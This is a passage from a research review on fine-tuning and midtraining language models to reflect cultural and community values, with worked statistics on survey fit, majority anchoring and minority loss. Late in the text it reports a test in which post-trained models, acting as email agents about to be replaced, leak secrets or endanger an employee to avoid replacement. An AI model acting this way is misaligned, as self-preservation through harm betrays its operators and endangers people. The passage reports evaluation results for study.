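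Gains of this size are easier to judge against a simple baseline. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, had models play individual respondents from twelve countries, each described in about 60 words. One was a 68-year-old Australian Catholic with strongly traditional views. The models trained on 15 questions and then answered six new ones. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6%. Fine-tuning raised one Qwen model's accuracy from 38.4% to 53.0%, just above that baseline, and the best model's from 49.7% to 57.9%.

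The fine-tuned models had not seen the answers to the new questions, so matching this baseline is an achievement. But matching it requires no information about how Kenyans differ from Germans, and the best model beat it by only about five points. The personas also contained information about some of the answers, because two of the six test questions had been used to calculate the value scores that the personas described. Ziaei reports that omitting those two questions did not change the overall pattern.

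None of these new questions concerns a rare value. The World Values Survey covers trust, religion and politics because people everywhere have views on them, and all three are common in pretraining text. The African results come closest to addressing an underrepresented group. Even there, the Llama model kept about three-quarters of its gain on the trained questions when the prompt named the wrong country, so most of the gain did not depend on knowing anything about the right one.

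### Examples from a neighbouring culture

A small community might hope to borrow examples from a larger neighbour with similar customs. Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025) tried this with thirteen Arab countries in *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*. They gave models twelve examples from one country, either in the prompt or through DITTO, a variant of DPO that repeatedly trains a model to prefer the given examples. They then tested the models on customs across the region, in areas such as food, weddings and family relationships, using items with one correct and two incorrect endings.

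The gain in accuracy, averaged over four models, both methods and two test formats, ranged from 1.6 points with examples from Yemen to 5.0 points with examples from Syria. The largest gains probably had little to do with culture, because the examples seem mainly to have taught one model, Gemma, how to answer multiple-choice questions. Gemma started at 34.6% on the multiple-choice test, hardly better than the 33% it would get by guessing, and DITTO raised its accuracy by 22.8 points on average. The same training added only 0.7 points in the other format, which uses the probability that the model gives to the correct ending.

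Examples from Indonesia and the United States worked as well as or better than Arab ones on the multiple-choice test. Almheiri and colleagues see this as evidence that cultural common sense transfers beyond the Arab world, but we would expect the same result if examples from anywhere can teach the test's format. The gains were also unreliable. ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, scored 14.9 points lower on the test when its prompt included the examples.

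A neighbour's examples could still help the farming community if the neighbour shared its norm. But twelve examples of local customs are unlikely to teach a rule that the neighbour doesn't follow. This experiment also did not test whether a model would recommend the customs it had learned.

### From ratings to moral judgements

Survey training would be more useful if it also changed what models do outside surveys. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained three models only on ratings and then examined their moral judgements. They wrote 594 short statements about ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work, including achievement, security, conformity and benevolence. To weaken a value, they trained the model to rate every statement about it 1 out of 6 and to keep its original ratings for all other statements.

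They also trained a control version of each model on the same prompts with that model's original ratings, so any difference between the two versions should come from the changed ratings and not from practice with the format. The 2021 GPT-3 experiment had no such control.

On new statements about the weakened value, the average rating fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points, while ratings for the other values moved by only 0.2 to 0.6. The researchers then used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model that cares less about security should be more inclined to blame the writer. The three possible verdicts are that the writer is wrong, not wrong, or somewhere in between, and the score is

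Δ*p*(expected verdict) − Δ*p*(opposite verdict) + ½ Δ*p*(remaining verdict),

where Δ*p* is the difference in probability between the trained model and the control. If ten percentage points of probability move from one verdict to its opposite, the score is 20.

The average scores were 5.1 for Falcon, 10.6 for Llama and 18.5 for Qwen. Even Qwen's score corresponds to a shift of only about nine percentage points between opposite verdicts. With the same amount of data, DPO and a method that directly alters a model's internal activity had almost no effect or moved the verdicts the wrong way. GPT-4o labelled which value was at stake in each post, and two people who checked 290 of the labels generally found them reasonable.

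Fine-tuning also somewhat changed how models behaved in text-based games, where a model makes a series of choices. Weakening the value of achievement lowered the game scores of all three models. Weakening the value of power had mixed effects, perhaps because the training statements were about legitimate influence and reputation, while the games measured harmful ways of seeking power.

One value, conformity, did not carry over to the Reddit posts at all. The models learned to rate it lower, but their verdicts on the posts moved slightly in the wrong direction. Nie and colleagues noticed that about three-quarters of the conformity statements contained words of restraint, such as "follow", "obey" and "rules". They had GPT-4o rewrite the statements to describe actions, and all three models' scores became positive. Rewriting statements about other values in terms of restraint had the opposite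 effect. For universalism, Qwen's score fell from 14.6 to −11.8.

This matters for the farming community because half of its norm is a prohibition. The examples still have to rule out repayment, but they may work better if they also describe what a person does instead. "Carry the seed past your neighbour's house to the next family that needs it" might work better than "Obey the rule against repaying your neighbour." This is a guess, since the experiment tested ratings of broad values, not written advice.

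The experiment offers limited evidence about rare values because the researchers chose the target ratings themselves and used common values that the models already rated highly. When the researchers tried to strengthen values instead, the scores moved in the intended direction by only 0.6 to 3.6, partly because they had little room to rise. Scores for a community's rare norm would have more room to rise, but the community would need to strengthen something the model hardly represents, which the experiment didn't test.

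### Adding stories to survey answers

Adilazuarda and colleagues suspected that survey answers lack the context a model needs to act on a value. They trained a separate version of each model for ten cultures, which they defined by language and country, and had each version decide whether texts in various languages were offensive. If survey training captures a culture, the Korean version should do best on Korean texts, the Turkish version on Turkish texts, and so on. They measured this with

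*D* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *M*<sub>*ii*</sub> / max<sub>*j*</sub> *M*<sub>*ji*</sub>,

where *n* is the number of cultures and *M*<sub>*ji*</sub> is the score of the version for culture *j* on texts from culture *i*. *D* is 1 if every version does best on its own culture's texts.

A Llama model already trained to follow instructions reached only 0.76 when fine-tuned on survey answers alone. Its average score on the task also fell slightly, from 30.0 to 28.0 out of 100, although the share of unusable answers halved. The base version improved from 23.8 to 27.2, but it also gave fewer unusable answers, so it may just have become better at following instructions.

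The researchers then added both Wikipedia articles about each culture and NormAd, a collection of social norms with everyday situations in which they apply. The table shows *D* for three instruction-tuned models.

| Training data | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey answers and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey answers and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
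| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

According to the paper's abstract, narratives consistently make the cultures more distinct than survey data alone does. In the table, only combining survey answers with NormAd does so for all three models, and for Gemma and Qwen the improvement is just 0.02. Adding NormAd raised Llama's average score on the task by about eleven points but hardly changed the other two models' scores. Wikipedia helped much less, possibly because its articles describe a culture without showing how its members would judge a particular case.

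This is mildly encouraging, because the farming community's answers about seed and livestock are more like NormAd's situations than like survey ratings. But the ten cultures included the United States, China and Germany, and judging whether a text is offensive is quite different from giving advice.

*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) extends the idea to training on conversations in which language models role-play people in social situations. It reports that this training made several models fit cultural values better. The conversations supply context that ratings lack, but because language models write them, the method would probably help least where pretraining text is scarcest.

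### What a survey score measures

Most of these results depend on survey scores, which are an uncertain guide. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind such scores: that a model's fit to a culture belongs to the model and does not depend on the design of the test, that a good fit on a few issues predicts a good fit on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. Training on a small set of questions relies on the second assumption. They conclude that survey-based evaluation has significant limitations and needs systematic checks.

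Cao and colleagues ran one such check. When they shuffled the order of the answer options, their fine-tuned Llama model's average similarity score fell from 0.823 to 0.782. As they note, this reduction is small compared with the effect of fine-tuning. But naming the wrong country lowered the score to 0.786, so the order of the options mattered about as much as which country the model was supposed to represent.

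A model can also fit many countries moderately well by giving middling answers for all of them. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries lay very close together, near the middle of almost every scale. Such answers are seldom extremely far from any population's average, even if the model cannot tell the countries apart. The study therefore also measures how far a model's answers for a country differ from the global average.

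A model that predicts a group's answers perfectly may not necessarily act on the group's values. Every training pair in the Singapore study begins with an instruction to respond as a member of some subgroup, so the model learns what such a person would say. As in the earlier experiments with system prompts, what it learns may affect its responses only when the prompt includes that kind of instruction.

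To find out, the farming community would have to ask the model about the hospital bill without mentioning itself. It could also adapt the wrong-country control by naming a different farming community that does expect repayment. If the model gave both communities the same advice, it would have learned an answer without learning which community holds the norm.

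## Who gains and who loses when average fit improves

A model's fit to a group is an average over its members, so it can improve while some members get worse answers. In the Singapore study, fit improved for every subgroup, though not equally, but in other studies it got worse for some groups.

### How an average can hide a loss

Suppose 60% of the farming community believe a household must never repay its helper, while 40% think a small gift in return is acceptable. Each member asks a model for advice, and the model agrees with a member if its answer is the one that member would have given.

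| The model's answers | Agreement with the 60% | Agreement with the 40% | Average agreement | Gap to the community's split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half one way, half the other | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10 points |
| In the same 60/40 split as the community | 60% | 40% | 52% | 0 points |
| Always the majority's view | 100% | 0% | 60% | 40 points |

In a community split 60–40, replacing a model that answers at random with one that always gives the majority's view would raise average agreement from 50% to 60%, but the minority would no longer get any advice it accepts. A model that reproduces the split exactly scores only 52%, because it often gives members the other side's answer. The model that always gives the majority's view therefore has the highest average agreement of the three, even though its answers are furthest from the community's actual split.

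Without information about who is asking, no model can match the views of more than 60% of members. But if the two sides lived in different villages, a model given each member's village could match everyone's views.

### A gain for some Americans and a loss for elderly Chinese people

In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele tested three open-weight models: Gemma3-12B from Google, Bielik-11B from the Polish group SpeakLeash, and Qwen3-4B from the Chinese company Alibaba. They created 72 personas from China, Slovakia and the United States that varied by sex, age group and education, and kept the 63 with at least ten matching respondents in the World Values Survey. Slovakia stood in for Poland, which is missing from the survey's seventh wave. Each model answered as each persona 100 times, rating how important God was in the persona's life.

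The researchers measured fit with the normalised Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far apart two answers are. Let *F*<sub>P</sub>(*k*) be the share of people who answer *k* or lower, and *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*k*) the same share of the model's answers. On a scale from 1 to 10, the distance is

(1/9) Σ<sub>*k*=1</sub><sup>9</sup> |*F*<sub>P</sub>(*k*) − *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*k*)|.

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical, and 1 when all the people answer at one end of the scale and the model always answers at the other. If 60% of people answer 10, 40% answer 1 and the model always answers 10, the two shares differ by 0.4 at every *k* from 1 to 9, so the distance is 0.4. If the 40% had answered 9 instead, the shares would differ only at *k* = 9, and the distance would be about 0.04.

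Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% answered 10, while Bielik answered 5 about 90% of the time. The distance was 0.365, so Bielik's answers would have to move an average of 3.3 points to match the men's. The table shows the average distance for each country before fine-tuning.

| Model | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
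| Gemma (United States) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

None of the models fitted its own country best, and the Chinese-built Qwen fitted Chinese people worst. It usually answered 7 or 8, while 52% of Chinese respondents answered 1. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that raters in Qwen's post-training preferred moderately religious answers to dismissive ones. They had no version of Qwen without that training to compare against, so this is a guess.

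The paper's description of Gemma as answering 7 for nearly every persona does not match its table. The average Chinese answer is 2.8, so a model that always answered 7 would have a distance of at least (7 − 2.8)/9, or about 0.47, from Chinese people. Gemma's distance was less than half that.

The researchers then used LoRA to fine-tune Bielik and Qwen on the five personas that each had fitted worst. They left out Gemma because their software gave no access to its parameters. Bielik's five personas were all American, and Qwen's were all Chinese. The training pairs, 1,180 for Bielik and 1,003 for Qwen, gave each persona's most common answers to survey questions unrelated to religion. The table shows the average change in distance on the question about God, where a negative number means a better fit.

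| Personas | Bielik, trained on Americans | Qwen, trained on Chinese people |
|---|---|---|
| The five used in training | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other Americans | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Slovaks | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Other Chinese people | +50.2% | +27.6% |

Bielik moved closer to all five of its training personas. Its average distance from the other 58 rose by 0.019, which was not statistically significant, but that average combines improvements for 20 of the 23 Slovak personas with declines for 20 of the 23 Chinese ones. Bielik's five worst-served personas were now all Chinese, and four of them were aged 65 or over. The worst-served were Chinese men of that age with little education. Their distance from the model more than tripled to 0.439, which was greater than the distance for any of the five Americans before training.

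Qwen got worse for four of the five personas it was supposed to help, although this could be chance with so few personas. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that its smaller size may be a reason, but it also had fewer training pairs and started further from its targets.

They conclude that fine-tuning moves the misfit from one culture to another, but the models may simply have learned to choose higher numbers from the unrelated training questions, and learned little about either country. Bielik was trained on Americans' answers and Qwen on Chinese people's, yet both seem to have given higher numbers afterwards, which fits religious Americans but not most Chinese people. A control model trained on randomly chosen people's answers could have tested this explanation. The study also used only one test question and one prompt wording. On that question, the fit for elderly Chinese people did get worse,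 but the cause is uncertain.

### One answer for every country

Training on a group's most common answers leaves out people who answered differently. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained models on individuals' answers instead, and the models still became more uniform. The study used 31 World Values Survey questions, on subjects such as trust, immigration and elections, with answers from 14 countries. Answers from 20 people per country, with each question worded three ways, produced about 24,000 training examples. The researchers tested six models on 80 other people per country, with prompts that described each person's region, sex, age, class, education and marital status.

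Their measures are based on soft accuracy, which gives partial credit for near misses. For two answers *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> to a question with *K* ordered options, it is

1 − |*y*<sub>1</sub> − *y*<sub>2</sub>| / (*K* − 1).

Soft accuracy measures how closely two answers match. On a four-point scale of trust, neighbouring answers score 2/3. If the options have no order, identical answers score 1 and all others 0. Alignment is the average soft accuracy between a model's answer as a persona and the real person's answer. Diversity is the average of 1 minus the soft accuracy between a model's answers as two personas from different countries. Both are multiplied by 100.

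Alignment rose in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points. Diversity fell below 11 in all of them, compared with 37.9 among people. The last two columns show how often a model gave the most common human answer.

| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | After, without US and Australia | Most common answer, before | Most common answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 40.9% | 47.6% |
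| Llama 3 | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 40.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 41.6% | 56.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 40.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen 3 | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 38.5% | 52.3% |
| Mistral | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 40.2% | 54.8% |

Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern as majority anchoring, in which a model gives everyone the most common answer. On a question about attendance at religious services, for example, the fine-tuned models mostly gave the answer that 39% of people had chosen. But this is only part of the explanation. After fine-tuning, Gemma gave practically the same answer to a question whichever person it was supposed to be, yet less than half of its answers matched the most common human one, so it must often have given everyone a less common answer.

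When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, for example, 53.8% of people chose "Trust somewhat", while nearly all the fine-tuned models chose "Do not trust very much" every time. The paper presents this as a cautious choice that is close to most people's answers. But by its own measure, soft accuracy, the majority's answer would have scored higher. If the few people whose answers the paper doesn't list trusted foreigners completely, always answering "Trust somewhat" would have scored about 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the models' answer.

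To test whether answers from dominant Western countries were responsible, the researchers repeated the training without the United States and Australia. Diversity fell just as sharply, and in four of the six models it ended up lower than when those countries were included. Training on all 14 countries raised alignment with the Nigerian group that the models fitted worst in three models, hardly changed it in one, and lowered it in two, by 16% and 27%. Without the two Western countries, alignment with this group fell in all six models, by between 3% and 24%. The paper's claim that fine-tuning harmed this group in every model family is therefore true only of the training without those countries.

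The human diversity of 37.9 is not a fair target for the models, because people from different countries may disagree as individuals and not because of their countries. Suppose every country were split 60/40 in the same way on a yes-or-no question. Two people picked at random from different countries would disagree 48% of the time, giving a human diversity of 48 even though the countries are alike. A model that gave its best guess for each persona would rightly give the same answer every time, so its diversity would be 0.

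Zhang and colleagues always took the model's most probable answer, so a model that had learned the 60/40 split perfectly would look as if it had forgotten the minority. They read the original models' answers in the same way, so the fall in diversity still shows that changing the persona altered the top answer much less after fine-tuning. Some of the lost variation may have been noise, though, which would help explain why alignment rose at the same time.

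### The proposed low-rank cause

Zhang and colleagues suggest that this flattening follows from how neural networks learn. A network's internal activity can vary in many independent directions, and the number of directions it uses is called its rank. Training tends to favour low-rank solutions. They hypothesise that pretraining has already taken up most of the available directions, and that the few left for fine-tuning can capture strong patterns but not finer differences between groups.

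To look for evidence, the study recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for every question, before and after fine-tuning, and pooled them across questions. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons in the original pool were still in the pool after fine-tuning. In most models, there were also fewer than half as many newly active neurons as there were neurons in the original pool.

These results fit the hypothesis but give it little support. A count of active neurons does not measure rank, and causation could run the other way, since a model that has learned to give one answer per question may need fewer neurons. The researchers also did not test whether fine-tuning on material unrelated to culture would change the active neurons just as much. They acknowledge that their analysis is not a rigorous causal test.

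### Training that keeps the minority

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that models fine-tuned with LoRA could match the variety of human answers given enough examples. LoRA allows only low-rank changes to the parameters, so we would expect it to make flattening worse if a shortage of directions made flattening unavoidable.

They measured variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical,

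*C* = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *p*(*a*)²,

where *p*(*a*) is the probability of answer *a*. For a population split 60/40, *C* is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A model that always gives the majority's answer has a *C* of 1, so the ratio of its *C* to the population's is 1.92. A ratio above 1 means that the model's answers are too uniform, and a ratio below 1 that they are too varied.

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four models of two to four billion parameters on individual answers to three surveys, including the World Values Survey. Each prompt described the respondent's demographic group. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median ratio stayed within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Smaller datasets sometimes did harm. For the one model that started near the human level, the median ratio rose to 2.22 on an American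 survey before it recovered. A community with a hundred answers would have far fewer than 3,000 examples.

They also prove that the difference between the two values of *C* cannot exceed the square root of the sum that Cao and colleagues minimised in training. That sum measures how far the model's distribution is from the human one. For a 60/40 population and a model that answers 70/30, the limit is 0.15 and the actual difference is 0.06. A model that fits the whole distribution closely therefore cannot give much more uniform answers than the people it imitates.

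This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who also trained on individual answers and used far more than 3,000. At least part of the discrepancy probably comes from how the researchers read the model's answers, because Skobelev and colleagues used the probabilities of all the options instead of just the top answer. They also measured variety within a group, while Zhang and colleagues measured differences between countries. A model could have the right amount of variety within every group and still fail to distinguish the groups. If a group split 60% to 40%, the model could even reverse those shares without changing *C*.

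In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether the choice of target matters. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 22 American groups' answers to more than 3,000 survey questions, then measured the Wasserstein distance on other questions.

| Training target | Distance |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.173 |
| Only the group's most common answer | 0.163 |
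| Each answer repeated in proportion to its share | 0.107 |
| The group's whole distribution of answers | 0.106 |

Training on the most common answer alone gave only about 15% of the improvement from training on the whole distribution. Repeating answers in proportion to their shares worked almost as well as using the exact distribution, so the data has to include the minority's answers, but their form makes little difference. This is good evidence that targets like those of Czolgowski and Iyasele cause a substantial part of the misfit.

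The fine-tuned model also distinguished between groups. Americans with similar levels of education tend to answer similarly. Unlike the original model, the fine-tuned model reproduced this pattern, even for education groups missing from its training data.

The model's fit improved for all 22 groups, perhaps because Suh and colleagues used the same number of training examples for each. Its answers were still furthest from those of Hindus and Muslims, at a distance of about 0.16, compared with roughly 0.10 for most groups. But each of these two groups made up less than 1% of respondents in one of the surveys, so the survey figures for them are unreliable. Two samples of Muslims drawn from the same survey data would differ by about 0.09, and two samples of women by only 0.01. Allowing for this sampling error, the model's fit to Hindus and Muslims was probably not much worse than its fit to women.

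Small models and low-rank adapters do not seem to be the main problem. Suh and colleagues used LoRA throughout, and a Llama 3 model ten times as large did only slightly better, with a distance of 0.094. Zhang and colleagues trained for a single pass through the data, and more passes might have restored some of the differences between countries.

More data may not solve the problem in preference optimisation. Skobelev and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters favoured conventional answers, and note that it is hard to represent a divided population with a single reward. Both effects persist however many preferences a developer collects.

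### Separate adapters

Another possible remedy is to train a separate LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters, for each group. The original parameters stay the same, so an adapter trained for Americans could not affect the answers for Chinese people unless someone loaded it for them. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe OpinionGPT, in which Haller and colleagues trained eleven adapters for different perspectives on one Llama 2 model. Haller and colleagues reported that these adapters captured the perspectives more precisely than full fine-tuning of a smaller model, but that comparison does not separate the effect of the adapters from the effect of model size.

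Suh and colleagues tested a related method called Modular Pluralism, in which several models learn from the writing of different communities and another model chooses among their answers. It reduced errors in predicting the most common answer from 72.7% to 55.6%. But its distance from the full distributions of answers was 0.285, worse than the 0.178 from giving every option equal probability. This may be partly because the final model had been post-trained and tends to put nearly all its probability on one option, so the result is a weak test of separate adapters. Adilazuarda and colleagues trained one version per culture on survey answers and found that separate versions don't always learn what is distinctive about a group.

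Czolgowski and Iyasele propose keeping a single adapter and penalizing it during training whenever its fit to other groups gets worse, but they have not tested this. The penalty can only protect groups for which the developer has data. With separate adapters, somebody must decide which one to load for each user, and members of a group with its own adapter can still disagree.

### When the group itself disagrees

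A model trained on survey answers can at least learn that a group is split. The farming community's dataset, however, would normally give only one answer to each question, whoever the community chooses to write it. If all hundred answers forbid repayment, the 40% who accept a small gift are left out, just as they are when researchers train on the most common answer.

The community could instead write 60 answers one way and 40 the other. Even if the model learned this split exactly, which is doubtful with so few examples, it would be useful to a pollster but wouldn't give individual members good advice. A member who asked about the hospital bill would get only one answer. If the model always gave its most probable answer, everyone would hear the majority's view. If it chose at random in proportion to the probabilities, members would hear the opposite of their own view 48% of the time.

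If members' views differ by something that users can mention, such as their village, the examples can include that detail, much as Suh and colleagues named a group in each prompt. Otherwise, the answers can describe the disagreement: "Many families here would give nothing back. Some accept a small gift, so ask your cousin's household which custom it follows." The model could give this answer to every member without hiding either view.

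None of the fine-tuning experiments above tested such answers, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by Meister and colleagues in which models described a group's range of opinion more accurately than they reproduced it in repeated answers. But when Suh and colleagues showed the Llama 2 model five examples and asked it to write out the percentages, its distance was 0.186, slightly worse than the 0.173 they got from its probabilities.

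To find out whether a minority has lost, the community would have to score the model separately for that minority, with enough people to make the score reliable. Czolgowski and Iyasele excluded personas with fewer than ten respondents, and Skobelev and colleagues evaluated only groups with at least 60. A community of twenty thousand could easily find 60 people who accept a small gift, but a dozen newcomer families with their own custom could lose without any of these scores showing it.

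## Adding the missing text before fine-tuning

A small set of examples seems to work best when it brings out something the model already represents, so the obvious remedy for a rare value is to add text about it before fine-tuning. The farming community would midtrain a model on documents in which households pass help on and never repay the giver, then fine-tune it on the hundred answers. The model would learn what the norm is and why people hold it from the documents, and learn to give advice accordingly from the answers.

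### From a statement of values to a collection of documents

Developers first write a statement of the values and have language models turn it into thousands of varied documents. They then midtrain a model on those documents and fine-tune it on a smaller set of demonstrations.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how they produced such documents. They invented a sea-trading world in which AI clerks assign crews to trade runs under a charter. A crew qualifies for a run if its skill rating is at least the run's difficulty, it has made fewer than three runs that week, and it has any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year, and three further rules break ties. The charter never mentions cost.

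The researchers split the charter into twelve topics and planned two kinds of document for each, one that works through a concrete case and one that only describes the practice. A planning model combined 36 subject areas with 68 types of document, such as incident reports, meeting minutes, newspaper articles and oral histories, and gave each document a title, an audience and a summary. Four models, each given the text of the charter, wrote the documents, then criticised and rewrote their own drafts. A judge model checked, among other things, that each document stated the rule correctly and added no criteria. About 81% of the main batch passed these checks and the automatic filters for copying and duplication.

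Midtraining then used ordinary next-word prediction, with an equal amount of general text mixed in. The main collection about the charter had 47.5 million tokens, and the models trained on it four times, for a total of 190 million. The farming community's collection might include letters, the minutes of a savings fund and newspaper stories about families who pass help on.

### One set of cheese preferences, two values

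Added documents could also clarify which value a set of examples is meant to teach. The community's answers about seed often fit the common idea of "paying it forward" as well as they fit the norm, so the answers alone do little to teach a model the norm instead.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) created this kind of ambiguity on purpose in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They wrote conversations in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might hold these preferences because they like affordable things, because they like American things, or simply as a matter of taste. The researchers then wrote two model specs, which are documents in which a developer describes how a model should behave. One spec explained the preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They midtrained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents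 about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

The first model preferred affordable items in art, transport and fashion, which the conversations never mentioned. The second gave more pro-American answers to questions about economic and cultural policy. Models given the documents and general instruction training, but not the cheese conversations, showed the values less strongly. The results are averages over four training runs.

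The cheese examples have an *r* of 1 in the earlier formula for selection, so adding more of them would not favour either value. The documents change the prior odds instead, and a community could use such documents to favour its norm over "paying it forward".

However, the experiment did not teach a rare value. Bargain-hunting and American patriotism are common in web text, so the base model had almost certainly learned much about both. The documents only had to link a familiar value to a taste in cheese. The experiment shows that documents can control the direction in which a value generalises, but not that they can supply a value the model lacks.

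Even this effect is not fully reliable. Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment on six models and measured whether the documents and the examples reinforced each other. If *T*(*d*, *e*) is how strongly a model shows the value, where *d* and *e* are 1 if it received the documents or the examples and 0 if it did not, the reinforcement is

[*T*(1,1) − *T*(0,1)] − [*T*(1,0) − *T*(0,0)].

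The first bracket is the effect of the documents on models that also received the examples, and the second is their effect on models that did not. Of the twelve results (six models, two values each), six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The Llama model had the largest pro-American result, at 0.160, but its affordability result of −0.040 was not significant.

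This measure is stricter than a community would need, because a model that learned the whole value from the documents alone would satisfy the community but score zero. The researchers also trained each model only once. Still, their results are a good reason not to expect the effect in every model.

### Fewer demonstrations and better reasons

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether the method works when the test looks nothing like the demonstrations. In the test, the model acts as a company's email agent, discovers that it may soon be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The demonstrations were short conversations with one question and one answer, and involved no email or tools. The spec explains, for example, why fear of being shut down can undermine good judgement, and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The table shows how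 often two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters, both already post-trained, took the harmful action.

| Training | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues tested the researchers' released models and got similar figures for the last row, 3% and 11%. The documents made a very large difference for Qwen2.5, but for Qwen3 the demonstrations alone had removed most of the harmful behaviour.

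The documents also reduced the number of demonstrations the models needed. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 did as well as it would have without them on about 40 times as many demonstrations. For Qwen3, the figure was about 60 times when the demonstrations had no written-out reasoning and 10 times when they did. With the largest sets of demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about equally well with or without the documents, but both versions scored too close to zero for the test to distinguish them.

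The smallest set in the experiment had 1,250 demonstrations, and each size had only one training run, so the forty-fold reduction in the data needed may not hold for smaller datasets. If it did, the community's hundred answers would be as effective as four thousand. Honesty and concern for others' safety are also common in pretraining text, so the reduction might be much smaller for a value that the model has to learn from scratch.

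The same researchers compared three specs that share five core rules. The first gives only the rules, the second also explains the reasons behind each rule, and the third instead divides each rule into detailed subrules and is as long as the second. Adding either explanations or subrules reduced harmful behaviour. The researchers also counted how often a model misused its own safety rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with only the rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

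The farming community's documents should probably explain that families never repay a gift because repayment would turn it into a loan and end the tie between them. A model that has learned only the rule might decide that a basket of fruit isn't a repayment. If it also knows the reason, it can consider whether the fruit would settle the debt.

### An invented set of rules

None of these values was missing from the pretraining text. The charter for trading crews is a better test in this respect because the researchers made it up, although they based it loosely on egalitarian principles that a model would know. Seven of its clauses can decide which crew gets a run. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on 8,192 assignments that all followed the charter, but only five of these clauses ever decided an assignment. A control group had seen no documents about the charter.

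The control models learned the five demonstrated clauses as well as the midtrained models did. This is some of the clearest evidence so far for the acquisition account, because fine-tuning alone taught the models rules that no corpus contained. But the fine-tuning took thousands of examples, and applying the rules only requires comparing numbers and checking a list. Deciding whether a norm about gifts covers a hospital bill takes a different kind of judgement.

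The documents mattered for the two clauses that the demonstrations left out. The table shows how often the models followed them.

| Model | Without charter documents | With charter documents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, 110 billion parameters | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 26% | 37% |

The documents helped, but the larger model still broke these two clauses almost half the time. Many of the documents contained worked examples of the clauses. When the researchers replaced those documents with the same amount of text that only described the clauses, the gain shrank in both models. For the farming community, stories in which a family receives money for a hospital bill and then helps somebody else would probably be more useful than essays about generosity.

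A second invented subject, a programming language called "Python 4" with eight unusual rules, produced a more worrying result. The researchers midtrained models on documents about all eight rules, then fine-tuned them on code that demonstrated four. As fine-tuning went on, the models followed those four rules more often and the other four less often, at every model size. Similarly, fine-tuning on a hundred answers about farming could weaken what a model had learned from documents about illness and money. Varied answers would reduce this risk.

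Prohibitions may be especially hard to teach through documents. Baines and colleagues cite work by Mayne and colleagues in which models failed to learn negations from their training text. A model that reads many times that a family did *not* repay its neighbour may mostly learn to associate neighbours with repayment. The advice to describe what people do instead therefore applies to documents as well as examples.

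Model size also matters. A four-billion-parameter Gemma model behaved the same with or without midtraining, at every amount of text tested, up to 50 million tokens. Most results come from a single training run per condition, so small differences between models mean little.

### Compassion for animals

Concern for animals is the nearest case of a real value with less support in the corpus. For *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to generate a few thousand documents, such as institutional reports and policy papers. The documents present attention to animal welfare as part of competent decision-making, without telling the reader to care about animals. They also claim that empathy for nonhuman beings comes naturally to well-trained AI assistants.

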